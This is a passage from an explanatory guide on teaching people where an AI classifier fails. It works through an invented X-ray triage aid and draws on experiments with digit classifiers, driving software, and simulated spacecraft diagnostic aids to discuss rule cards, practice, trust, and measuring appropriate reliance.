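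One group of participants filled the site by exploring the test images of hand tools and posting what they noticed. They wrote about the classifier's performance in different conditions, its shortcomings and tricks for getting a correct label. Most of their explanations described general patterns, which is what a tutorial needs. A second group explored the same images without using the site and listed its findings in a spreadsheet. The two groups' findings matched except on one or two points.

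That is encouraging, since it suggests that a handful of people can find a system's main faults without help from its developers. But finding them was probably easier than usual, because both groups had test images with the conditions laid out and the right answers marked. That also made the groups likely to have the same blind spots. Doctors who use the X-ray aid would see one image at a time and often wouldn't learn the right answer for days.

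*Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* (Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people with access to such explanations understood the classifier better, and were more satisfied, than people without them. The site could be most useful to a tutorial writer as a steady source of leads after the system is in use. Somebody would still have to check the posts, because a popular explanation can be wrong.

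### Deciding which boundaries are worth teaching

By now the writer may have dozens of failures and room to teach perhaps five. Whether users can do better than the system beyond the boundary matters more for choosing among them than how far the system's accuracy drops.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 80% of X-rays from either type of scanner. The doctor should then follow the aid on images from fixed scanners, where it is right 95% of the time, and judge alone on portable ones, where it is right only 70% of the time. Over the 1,000 cases, the expected numbers of correct decisions are:

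| What the doctor does | Fixed | Portable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges alone | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Always follows the aid | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Follows on fixed, judges alone on portable | 760 | 160 | 920 |

Even perfect use of the rule adds only two percentage points to what the doctor would get by always following the aid. The gain depends on how common the condition is and on how much better the user is there:

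gain = share of cases × (user's accuracy − system's accuracy) = 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.02

If the aid were right on 85% of portable images, the doctor should follow it there too, as with the analyst's dusk clips. The writer can't tell this from an error log alone, and has to compare the aid's errors with users' accuracy in the same conditions. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have built a similar comparison into algorithms that choose what to teach.

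A more precise boundary can help more than a second lesson. Suppose half of the portable images show patients lying down, and the aid is right on only 50 of those 100 but on 90 of the 100 showing patients sitting up. A doctor who overrides the aid only for patients lying down gets 760 + 90 + 80 = 930 cases right, ten more than with the simpler rule. A doctor who knew exactly which 100 answers were wrong, and judged 80 of those cases correctly, would get 980 right. The 980 figure is optimistic, because images the aid gets wrong are probably hard for people too.

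By the same arithmetic, a lesson about failures can backfire. Each time the doctor overrides the aid on a fixed-scanner image, the chance of a correct decision falls from 95% to 80%. If the lesson about portable scanners also makes the doctor override the aid on one in six fixed-scanner images (about 133 of the 800), the doctor makes 20 fewer correct decisions, which cancels the whole gain. Doctors therefore need to learn the aid's strength on fixed-scanner images as thoroughly as its weakness on portable ones.

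## Building lessons from worked cases

After choosing which boundaries to teach, the writer needs to turn each one into a lesson, built mainly from worked cases. A worked case shows a specific input, the system's output, the right answer and what to learn from it. For the X-ray aid, this might be an image that the aid marked urgent, a radiologist's finding that nothing was wrong, and a note that the patient was lying flat.

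Klein and Mueller's Experiential User Guide relied on guided experience with the software, whereas the writer of a cognitive tutorial picks the cases in advance. This lets a doctor see failures in twenty minutes that might take months to turn up on the ward, but poorly chosen cases can leave the doctor with false beliefs about the aid.

### From a list of problems to a rule

Linja's method for writing lessons builds on the group's authoring guide in the XAITK toolkit. The lesson writer begins by collecting problems, workarounds and surprising outputs, along with stories and examples that could later serve as cases. The writer shouldn't rank anything or write learning objectives at this stage. This seems wise, because someone who decides early that portable scanners are the problem will collect cases involving them and may never notice that the patient's position matters more.

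The author then chooses the objectives, considering who the learners are, how they will use the system, what other training they get and how much time there is. Each objective becomes a rule about the output to expect from a certain kind of input. Linja wants the rule to cover which features matter and how much, the likely reason, the context in which it applies, and what change to the input would change the output. It should also be short enough to state easily, and it only has to be true most of the time.

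The rules should describe how the system behaves in the users' field, not its algorithms. This fits what Kieras found with the control panel, where knowledge of the device helped only when people could use it to infer what to do.

The table shows most of the formats Linja lists for teaching a rule, with invented examples for the X-ray aid.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Walkthrough | A radiologist talks through one image, from the scan to the decision |
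| Forced choice | The doctor picks which of two images the aid will get wrong |
| Inducing errors | The doctor crops an image until the aid's label changes |
| New problem with an expert's solution | The doctor decides on a case, then reads how an experienced colleague handled it |
| Counterfactual contrast | Two images differ in one respect and get different labels |
| Semifactual-counterfactual sequence | Several changes leave the label as it was, and then one changes it |
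| Rule training and untraining | The doctor learns a rule, and unlearns it when an update makes it false |
| Cheat sheet | A card next to the screen lists the conditions in which the aid is unreliable |

The list also includes the Mental Model Matrix and the ShadowBox method, in which trainees compare their choices in a scenario with those of experts. Linja's experiments focus on tutorials that start with a rule and don't compare all these formats.

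### The unclosed zero

Linja's lesson about handwritten zeros shows the whole process. The classifier sometimes confuses one digit with another, so Linja compared digits it had read correctly side by side with ones it had misread. For instance, it often read a 4 with a closed top as a 9. Linja found two to five such patterns for each of four pairs of digits, or about twenty in all.

For each pattern, the author then took 100 digits that had the feature and 100 that didn't, and counted the classifier's answers. The classifier misread 78 of the 100 unclosed zeros as sixes, and read 60 of the 100 closed zeros correctly. The author turned the two patterns with the highest rates for each pair into rules.

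Each rule has a one-page "rule card" with the rule in if-then form, pictures of cases where it holds and where it doesn't, the counts, and a one-line summary. The suggested reason for the unfinished-circle rule is that such a circle looks more like the sixes in the training data than like the zeros. Trainees spend at least a minute with the card before they practice, and after each prediction they get feedback on which rule applied and why.

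The card needs the count for closed zeros because a trainee who saw only the 78 might assume that the classifier gets closed zeros right, when it failed on 40 of those too.

Both counts suggest that the classifier misread at least 40% of all zeros, which is hard to reconcile with the 89.2% accuracy on test digits that Linja reports. The zeros probably came from a pool with far more errors than usual, because Linja chose the digits for the experiments so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and told the participants so.

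Suppose the 200 zeros came from a pool like that. Among the unclosed ones there were 78 errors for 22 correct answers, which is odds of about 3.5 to 1. In the pool as a whole the odds of an error were 1 to 1, but in ordinary use they would be 10.8 to 89.2, or about 0.12 to 1. If zeros are no harder than other digits, the odds for an unclosed zero in ordinary use are therefore

3.5 × 0.12 ≈ 0.43, which is a probability of 0.43 / 1.43 ≈ 30%

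So the classifier would get most unclosed zeros right, and someone who had learned to expect it to answer six would usually be wrong. The rule worked in the experiment because the test had the same mix of errors as the lesson. A tutorial for real users should take its counts from a sample of ordinary work, even if its example pictures come from elsewhere.

### Solved cases or practice

An author has to decide how much to show trainees and how much to let them work out. Educational psychologists call a problem with its full solution a worked example. According to Linja, worked examples give learners an expert's structure that they can reuse on similar problems. But they don't suit everyone equally well, and Linja cites a 2001 paper by Kalyuga and colleagues on when solving problems works better.

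Most of this research comes from school subjects and training in technical skills. For AI systems, the closest evidence is the last of Linja's four digit experiments. Each of 46 students learned about the different digit pairs in different ways, and then predicted the classifier's answers for new digits:

| Training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Rule card only | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | 88% |
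| Rule card, then practice | 91% |

The score for practice alone was not significantly different from the score for the card alone or for the two together. Either half of the lesson seems to provide most of the benefit on its own. The students who only practiced still got an explanation after every answer, so this wasn't a comparison with unaided problem solving. But the result suggests that an author with ten minutes of the doctors' time could have them practice and leave the card next to the screen. Linja also thinks the card may be most useful later, as a reminder.

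Another way to organize practice is to have people do the whole task before they see the answer. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) describes a tutorial for people who mark up snippets of text with software that suggests annotations. The user annotates a snippet, and the screen then shows the correct annotations next to the user's own, with a score and a description of every difference. One purpose is to let users get a sense of how accurate the automated suggestions are. As described, the feedback covers individual annotations but doesn't include a rule about where the suggestions fail, so users have to find the pattern themselves.

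Linja suggests that experts could skip the practice, because they can fit a new rule into what they already know. None of the experiments tested this, as all the participants were novices. It also matters what someone is an expert in, since a radiologist with twenty years' experience reading X-rays is still a beginner with a new aid.

### Contrasts

Linja's first experiment compared showing successes, errors or both. For each pair of digits, 58 students saw 40 examples of the classifier's answers, without any rule, and then made 32 predictions. Guessing would give 50%. Students who had seen only correct answers got 51% of the predictions right, and those who had seen only errors got 56%. Showing both gave 55% or 56%, depending on the order.

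Examples of errors helped only a little, and adding successes made no difference. The examples were probably the problem. Linja had picked them without regard to their features, so a zero that the classifier read correctly could differ in many ways from one that it misread. The classifier also misread both zeros as sixes and sixes as zeros.

In the next two experiments, Linja chose digits that fitted a pattern and taught only one direction. Students who saw only the examples improved to 69% correct and then 81%, but the test had also become easier, since students without any training improved to 65% and then 73%. The examples added four points in the first of these experiments and eight in the second. Trainees who got a rule card and practice in the second experiment reached 92%.

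For the X-ray aid, this is a reason to state the rule and to use pairs of images that differ as little as possible apart from the feature in question. The advice about pairs is an inference, because none of these experiments compared closely matched pairs with loosely matched ones.

### Asking for reasons

Linja cites 1989 work by Michelene Chi and colleagues on students who explain examples to themselves as they study. By doing so, the students turn the examples into rules they can use on new problems, and work out when each rule applies. An author could prompt trainees to do the same by asking them why they expect a certain output.

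The digit experiments didn't ask students to give reasons for their predictions. After the first experiment, Linja couldn't tell whether the students had found a real pattern in the classifier's errors or had assumed that it reads digits the way people do. Asking for reasons would have helped to settle this, so it is worth doing even if it teaches the trainee nothing.

Asking trainees to write down a reason may also do harm. The students who described slices of errors for Johnson and colleagues gave explanations that fitted the photos they saw but were often false. Someone who has written down a neat but wrong reason may hold on to it. Trainees should therefore get feedback on the reason as well as the prediction, so either a person has to read the answers or the tutorial's author has to offer a list of reasons to choose from.

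### The order of cases

The author of a lesson can group the cases in blocks, with all the successes before all the errors, or mix them (interleaving). Linja tested both orders because Rau and colleagues had found that order mattered when students learned fractions. With the digits, the mixed order gave 56% and the blocked order 55%, not a significant difference.

That result shouldn't count for much, because people had learned so little from the examples that neither order had much chance to help. Linja also cites Elizabeth and Robert Bjork's more general idea of "desirable difficulties", in which varied practice and frequent testing make learning feel harder but help people remember what they learn.

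Linja's tutorial on Tesla's driving software uses a reasonable compromise. The trainee reads one rule and practices it twice, then does the same with another rule. In the next four practice items, either rule might apply, and the trainee has to work out which. These mixed items resemble real work, where nobody tells people beforehand which rule applies.

### Does learning about an AI system work the same way?

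All of this assumes that people learn a system's limits in much the same way as they learn other things. *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) offers some basis for this assumption by connecting explanations of AI to long-running research on how people learn cues and categories from feedback. A doctor who learns the X-ray aid's limits is learning to sort images into those the aid probably gets right and those it probably gets wrong.

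But the digit task is simpler than the doctor's problem, because anyone can see that a badly drawn zero is a zero. The students only had to predict how the classifier would label it, whereas the doctor often doesn't know the right answer and has to judge both the image and the aid. The first experiment also tested students immediately after each lesson, so it can't show what they would have remembered a month later.

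The categories may also change over time. In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer argues that accurate mental models are harder to form for systems that use large language models, because these systems behave less predictably, work through ordinary language and keep changing. Lessons are much easier to write for an X-ray aid with two labels.

### A short tutorial for the X-ray aid

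The example below uses the invented figures from the hospital's log and an invented explanation of the aid's errors. It assumes that the hospital's image viewer shows a small tag with the scanner type and the patient's position. The doctor would read the following alongside the images.

1. The aid sorts chest X-rays into urgent and routine. On images from the fixed scanners it is right about 95 times in 100. Doctors who read the same images alone are right about 80 times in 100. Here are two fixed-scanner images. The aid marked one urgent, and the patient had a collapsed lung. It marked the other routine, and the patient was healthy. With images like these, go with the label unless you can point to something specific that contradicts it.

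2. If the image comes from a portable scanner and the patient was lying flat, the aid is right only about 50 times in 100. If the patient was sitting up, it is right about 90 times in 100. The likely reason is that the heart looks wider when a patient lies flat, and the aid mistakes the extra width for disease.

3. These two images show the same man on the same afternoon, and both come from the same portable scanner. At two o'clock he was lying flat. The aid marked the image urgent, but he had no urgent problem. At three o'clock he was sitting up. The aid marked that image routine, which was right.

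4. This woman was lying flat under a portable scanner, and a radiologist found nothing urgent. Which label do you think the aid gave the image? Write down your answer and your reason before you turn the page.

5. The aid marked it urgent. If you expected that because she was lying flat, you have understood the rule. If you expected it because the scanner was portable, look at the three o'clock image again, where the scanner was also portable and the aid was right. If you expected "routine", compare the width of her heart with the man's at two o'clock.

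6. When the tag reads "portable, lying", read the image before you look at the label, and decide by your own reading. Don't simply reverse the label, because it is right about half the time. If you are still unsure and the patient can safely sit up, ask for another image.

7. Here are six new images. For each one, would you rely on the aid's label or on your own reading?

| Case | Tag | Aid's label | Rely on | Right answer |
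|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portable, sitting | Urgent | The label | Urgent |
| 2 | Fixed, standing | Routine | The label | Routine |
| 3 | Portable, lying | Urgent | Your own reading | Routine |
| 4 | Portable, sitting | Routine | The label | Routine |
| 5 | Portable, lying | Routine | Your own reading | Routine |
| 6 | Fixed, standing | Urgent | The label | Urgent |

The doctor sees the last two columns only after answering all six cases. In case 5 the aid happens to be right, but relying on one's own reading is still the better policy. Without a case like this, doctors might conclude that the aid is always wrong about patients who are lying flat.

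Someone guessing has a one in 64 chance of getting all six right. Two cases per condition are enough to show roughly what a doctor has misunderstood, but even a careful doctor can make one mistake, so a hospital that wanted to certify people would need a longer test.

### How lessons go wrong

Trainees may learn a broader rule than the author intended, or the author may write a rule that is too broad. One of Linja's sample rules for machine translation is "The system does not consider context or idioms", illustrated by a translator that turns "She caught a cold" into "She captured a cold". Current systems translate that sentence correctly, and a user who believed the rule would waste a lot of time rewriting ordinary English.

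A doctor might remember only that the X-ray aid has problems with portable scanners. The total test score won't reveal this. The table shows how often doctors with different beliefs about the aid would choose their own reading in the six cases.

| What the doctor believes | Fixed | Portable, sitting | Portable, lying | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 |
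| The aid is bad with portable scanners | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 |
| The aid is always reliable | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 4 |
| The aid is never reliable | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 |

A doctor who has learned too broad a rule and a doctor who has learned nothing both score 4, so the author has to look at the answers for each condition separately to tell them apart. The first doctor needs more cases of patients sitting up, and the second needs to start again.

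Some trainees remember the cases instead of the rule. In Linja's second experiment, a few digits from the rule cards reappeared in the test, where students could have recognized them, so Linja removed the repeats for the third experiment. People who have memorized cases do well on images they have seen before and close to chance on new ones, and they tend to give reasons about a particular patient. An author can check for this by showing the man from the matched pair in a new image, where he is sitting up but otherwise looks much as he did at two o'clock. A doctor who remembers him as "the one the aid got wrong" will distrust the label.

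Failures can also make such an impression that people start to reject good advice. Linja measured the trust of the 47 students who took the driving tutorial. Their average rating of the software's reliability and competence fell from 3.10 before the training to 2.73 after it, while their rating of how well they understood and could predict it rose from 3.11 to 3.23. The drop could be an improvement if they had thought too highly of the software before. Ratings alone can't show whether they had, but test answers can help. For example, if doctors choose their own reading over the aid's on fixed-scanner images, the tutorial has discouraged them from using the aid where it works best.

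The mix of cases probably contributes to this. In the X-ray tutorial above, the aid is wrong on 3 of 11 images (27%), compared with 10% in the hospital's log. This is hard to avoid, because a tutorial with a realistic share of errors would need many more cases to teach the boundary. The tutorial helps by giving the real rates at the start, and repeating them at the end might also help.

Finally, a lesson may depend on cues that are missing from real work. Some of Linja's driving clips were hard to follow, so Linja added text, such as a warning that a car was coming from the left, and drew boxes or circles around the important parts of the picture. Every clip also froze just before the software acted, with the question "What will happen next?" Drivers on the road don't get these cues. People who do well on such clips can apply a rule once they are told when and where to look, but they might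 not notice the situation by themselves.

For the third digit experiment, Linja also removed every test digit that more than one rule could apply to. This made the training methods easier to compare, but real users can't skip ambiguous digits.

The X-ray tutorial has the same weakness if the viewer's tag is missing or often wrong. Doctors would learn the rule and pass the test, but they couldn't tell which images the rule applies to. An author can check for this by repeating part of the test in the hospital's actual viewer, during a normal shift if possible. If scores drop sharply there, the hospital should fix the tag before it trains anyone else.

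## Letting users explore the system and meet its failures

A prepared lesson covers only the questions its author thought of. A doctor who has finished the X-ray tutorial may still wonder whether the aid also has trouble with pacemakers. The doctor could find out by looking through more of the aid's results, or by giving it images that show pacemakers.

Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller think that explaining consists largely of this sort of exploration. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020), they argue that explaining is an activity, in which the instructor may also question the learner, so no sentence or image is an explanation in itself. They add that most explainable AI systems don't help users explore when and why the AI works badly. But *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), an earlier literature review from the same group, cautions that people who explore one case after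 another may still not understand the system as a whole.

### Browsing successes and errors

The group's Discovery Platform is a tool for exploring image classifiers. According to XAITK's *XAI Discovery Platform*, people use it to browse images alongside the classifier's answers and to search for cases with similar errors. It computes no explanations. It is meant to help people see what needs explaining and to let them test and compare their ideas.

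For every image, the platform needs the right answer and the classifier's ranking of its top ten categories. The ranking can separate errors that look alike. If the classifier labels two zeros as sixes, but "zero" is a close second for one and eighth for the other, the two errors may well have different causes. XAITK has demonstrations with handwritten digits and with about 50 types of aircraft.

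A version for the X-ray aid would offer less to explore, since the aid has only two labels, but a doctor could still use it to check a suspicion. Suppose the doctor looks at 40 images with pacemakers and finds that the aid was right on 36. That 90% matches the aid's usual accuracy, so there is no sign of a special problem with pacemakers. Without this check, the doctor might see one wrong result for a patient with a pacemaker and distrust the aid on such patients for years.

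XAITK has tested the platform on sets of 2,000 to 5,000 cases and suggests sampling from anything larger. A random sample can miss rare failures. If a hospital takes 2,000 images from an archive of 50,000, there is more than a one in three chance that the sample will miss a failure that affects one image in 2,000. The hospital could keep every error and sample only the successes, but this would make the aid look much worse than it is, as happened with Linja's unclosed zeros.

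### How long ordinary use takes

A doctor who skips all training and starts work will also meet the aid's failures eventually. In the hospital's log, 60 of the 1,000 cases are errors on images from portable scanners, which is 6%. The chance that a random case is anything else is 0.94, and the chance that n cases in a row are all something else is 0.94ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one such error in n cases is therefore 1 − 0.94ⁿ. For that to reach 95%:

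1 − 0.94ⁿ ≥ 0.95

0.94ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.94 ≈ 48.4

So the doctor needs 49 cases. For rarer failures, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, or about 3,000 cases for a failure that affects one image in 1,000.

Forty-nine cases might be only a few days' work, but one error isn't enough to show a pattern. On average, the 49 cases include about three errors on portable images and two on images from fixed scanners. A doctor who remembers the errors and forgets the successes could conclude that the scanner makes little difference. To notice that it does, the doctor has to remember that the three errors came from about ten portable images and the two from about 39 others. The doctor would need 103 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least three portable errors, and some of those errors will be on patients who were sitting up, which obscures the effect of lying flat.

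The calculation also assumes that the doctor finds out whenever the aid is wrong. If the hospital confirms the right answer in only one case in five, chosen at random, the doctor can notice such errors in only 1.2% of cases, and the calculated number of cases rises from 49 to 249.

One sentence about patients lying flat would save most of this time. Mueller and colleagues make the more general point that an explanation can reorganize what people believe with very little feedback, whereas trial and error is slow. But people who have only read about a failure may not act on what they read, which is the main reason to let them practice.

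### Free, guided and simulated practice

In free practice, users try whatever they like and can deliberately make the system fail. Mueller and colleagues include this in the top level of their scorecard, because users who create failures can work out the reasons for themselves. Creating failures is easy with handwritten digits, since someone can draw a closed zero, open a gap a little at a time and note when the classifier's answer changes to six. It is harder for doctors, because an X-ray they alter in software may not look like one a scanner would produce.

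Users may also explore in ways that teach them little. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that people typically didn't use interpretability tools as the designers intended. A doctor who already believes the aid is bad with images from portable scanners might look only at its errors on those images, and become more certain.

The evidence is mixed for guided practice, which gives users a task or a procedure to follow. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) ran an experiment in which 234 people used an AI system to help them judge whether reviews described real experiences. A debugging exercise intended to teach people to rely on the system appropriately improved neither their estimates of its performance nor their reliance on it.

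Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, had more success with an "after-action review" for AI, a structured procedure that people follow as they look for a system's faults. But finding faults is a different skill from deciding whether to accept an answer, and someone who is good at finding faults may still follow bad advice when busy.

In simulated practice, an instructor decides which failures occur and when. Pilots train this way for emergencies they may never meet. Van Paassen (2024), an aerospace engineer, argues that workplaces that introduce AI will still need simulator training with failures of both automation and equipment. There is some support from medicine too. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a 2006 study by Steadman and colleagues, in which simulation taught critical assessment and management skills better than problem-based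 learning did.

A hospital could build a simple simulation from its archive. Doctors would read old X-rays in the ordinary viewer with the aid's real labels, and see the right answer after each one. At 30 seconds per image, 49 cases would take about 25 minutes. The instructor could include more portable images than usual, as long as the doctors knew.

### What changes when trainees meet failures

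Some of the best evidence on simulated failures comes from experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology that long predate current AI systems. Participants supervised the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for ten seconds.

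Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning users about a diagnostic aid's failures with also letting them experience some. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one. They told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of the students also saw the aid raise no alarm for two of ten faults. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled eleven faults correctly, missed two, and finally misdiagnosed one.

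The students who had met failures checked the spacecraft more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault during the test, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. The groups were small, but the difference was very large. By the second missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared, at 18% and 22%. The other students had apparently learned the same lesson from the first miss. People who are shown failures may learn only what a real failure would have taught them anyway, but in a hospital the first real failure could harm a patient.

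The training didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the information they needed to check the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of the students followed the wrong one at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper with the opposite kind of training, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses. People who had experienced these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, so it seems that people learn to distrust each function separately.

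Another experiment on simulated process control left a week between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. In the test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the aid's misdiagnoses. The three kinds of training also produced different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

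People who have seen a diagnostic aid fail seem less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis, at least on the same day. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 students work with a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong, and every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had seen only correct diagnoses until then followed this last one, compared with two of the 44 who had seen the earlier failure. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

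In the longer sessions, an early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But these students kept checking throughout, opening 97% of the relevant information on average, compared with 92% among students who hadn't met a failure. Instructors therefore needn't worry too much if trust ratings return to their old level after training, because students may still check more.

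But checking didn't always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that showed it was wrong. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. More reminders to check probably wouldn't have helped these students. Having trainees say what they see before they accept or reject the system's answer might work better.

These results may be better than a hospital could expect. A careful student could use the spacecraft's readings to confirm whether a diagnosis was right, and so had little reason to reject a correct one. A second look at an X-ray is less conclusive, and a doctor who has become suspicious of the system may start to overrule correct labels.

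### Explaining why a system fails

Instructors usually want to tell trainees why a failure happened, but the explanation can lead trainees to trust the system too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues report three studies in which people looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. People trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

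So an explanation that can correct users' under-reliance on a good system can also make them over-rely on a bad one. This may be because an error seems less alarming once it makes sense. Mueller and colleagues raise a similar concern that explanations in general can make people more confident in a system without improving their understanding of it.

A doctor who learns from the X-ray tutorial why the aid misreads images of patients lying flat might find the mistake understandable and keep accepting the aid's labels. A tutorial that explains an error should therefore also give the aid's accuracy on such images and practice in recognizing them, as the X-ray tutorial does.

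### Successes first or failures first

First impressions of a system can last, so the order of successes and failures may matter more here than in Linja's digit experiment. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, recruited 116 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and analyzed the results of 111. Each person reviewed the same 40 photos of insects and other arthropods, with labels from a simulated classifier and highlighting meant to show the reason for each label. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after every five photos.

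The order affected only the people who knew about insects. Of the 28 who saw correct labels first, 21 said they began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. The 27 who saw the errors first mostly stayed distrustful. Although the last 19 labels were all correct, only 8 said their trust had risen, and 5 said it had fallen. One participant noticed the improvement but had found the early mistakes "too scandalous".

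Novices trusted the classifier in either order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognize the errors. People can't learn from failures they don't notice. In the spacecraft experiment on missed faults, the experimenter gave the students feedback after each part of the training to make sure they noticed the failures. Nourani and colleagues likewise recommend that designers show errors to novices and explain them.

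This was an extreme test, because the classifier got 21 cases wrong in a row. A system that is right 90% of the time has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting even its first three cases wrong. Distrusting the classifier was also reasonable, since it gave more wrong answers than right ones. The experiment shows that a very bad start can stop experts from noticing later improvement, but a single early error might do much less harm.

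Starting with successes also has a drawback. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system do well early tended to form a more accurate mental model of it but also to over-rely on it. A sensible compromise is to begin with a few typical successes and show the first failure soon after.

Novices may benefit more from learning the task itself. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports experiments on cancer diagnosis in which some novices had AI input only while they practiced. They later made more accurate diagnoses without AI than novices who had practiced without it, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. AI input during practice also helped novices judge the AI's later recommendations critically, so they departed from correct ones less often. In the first study the AI supplied a lot of information,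 so the benefit may have come more from that information than from seeing how the AI behaved. Still, people who can read the images themselves are probably better able to notice when the AI is wrong.

### How many failures, when and of what kind

One or two failures may be enough to make people check a system's answers. One Berlin experiment used two missed faults, and another used one wrong diagnosis. Teaching people where the failures happen takes more cases, including successes from both sides of the boundary.

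Trainees should experience the system's failures before they start real work, and may need to do so again later. Only one of the experiments above left at least a week between training and test, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts. A hospital could run a short session with archived images every few months. It shouldn't plant false labels in live work, where a doctor might act on one.

Training should also include any strange errors the system makes. Mueller and colleagues warn that reliance can collapse when an AI system fails in a way no human would. If the X-ray aid occasionally marks a blank image urgent, doctors should first see that with an instructor who can tell them how rarely it happens.

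Above all, people need to see each kind of failure that matters. The three errors in the sample X-ray tutorial are all false alarms. If people learn to distrust each function of a system separately, doctors who take it may become more careful about "urgent" labels but keep accepting "routine" ones, although a missed emergency is more dangerous than a false alarm. The author should add at least one emergency that the aid marked routine, and tell the doctors how often that happens.

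## Measuring whether users rely on the system appropriately

A hospital that has trained its doctors on the X-ray aid will want to know whether the training worked. The easiest check is to ask the doctors to rate the training's usefulness, their trust in the aid and their understanding of it, but a doctor could give high ratings on all three and still follow the aid when it is wrong.

### Satisfaction and trust

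*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and colleagues, 2018) proposes measures for judging whether an explanation has worked. Both this paper and the group's revised version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), include questionnaires on satisfaction and trust.

The satisfaction questionnaire asks, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail and seems complete. In a small check, eight volunteers gave an average of about 43 points to experts' explanations of things like cruise control and 30 points to deliberately poor ones, so the questionnaire can probably detect a very bad explanation. However, it measures whether people feel they understand, and *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that someone can be satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is piecemeal or wrong.

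Trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because good training may lower them, as it did for Linja's drivers. One item asks whether users can count on the tool "to be correct all the time", and a doctor who has understood the X-ray tutorial should disagree. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating the ratings while people use the system. This could show which failure made trust fall, but not whether the doctor had started to doubt the labels that warrant it.

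Ratings also predict behavior rather weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behavior, 20 of which also collected ratings. It concludes that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

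### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale of understanding and had them rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

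Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behavior. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI.

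Computed explanations can also make people think they understand a system better than they do. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training a spreadsheet-like display of how much each feature had contributed to a model's outputs. Forty people took part in a supervised study and 107 in an online one. Participants used explanations of single outputs to work out how the model behaved in general, but felt they understood it less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

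Tutorials can also give users an illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when something is explained to them, as in an online video. The illusion may be smaller for a rule about when the X-ray aid fails, since such a rule is closer to a fact or a procedure than to a mechanism, but that is a guess. A doctor could easily finish the tutorial thinking it was perfectly clear, yet be unable to say whether the rule covers patients who are sitting up.

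### Testing mental models

A better test is to have users predict what the system will do, as Linja did with handwritten digits. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends that they also say how confident they are and give a reason. For the X-ray aid, asking doctors whether the label will be wrong is more useful than asking what it will be, because a doctor can correctly predict "urgent" without knowing that "urgent" is a mistake.

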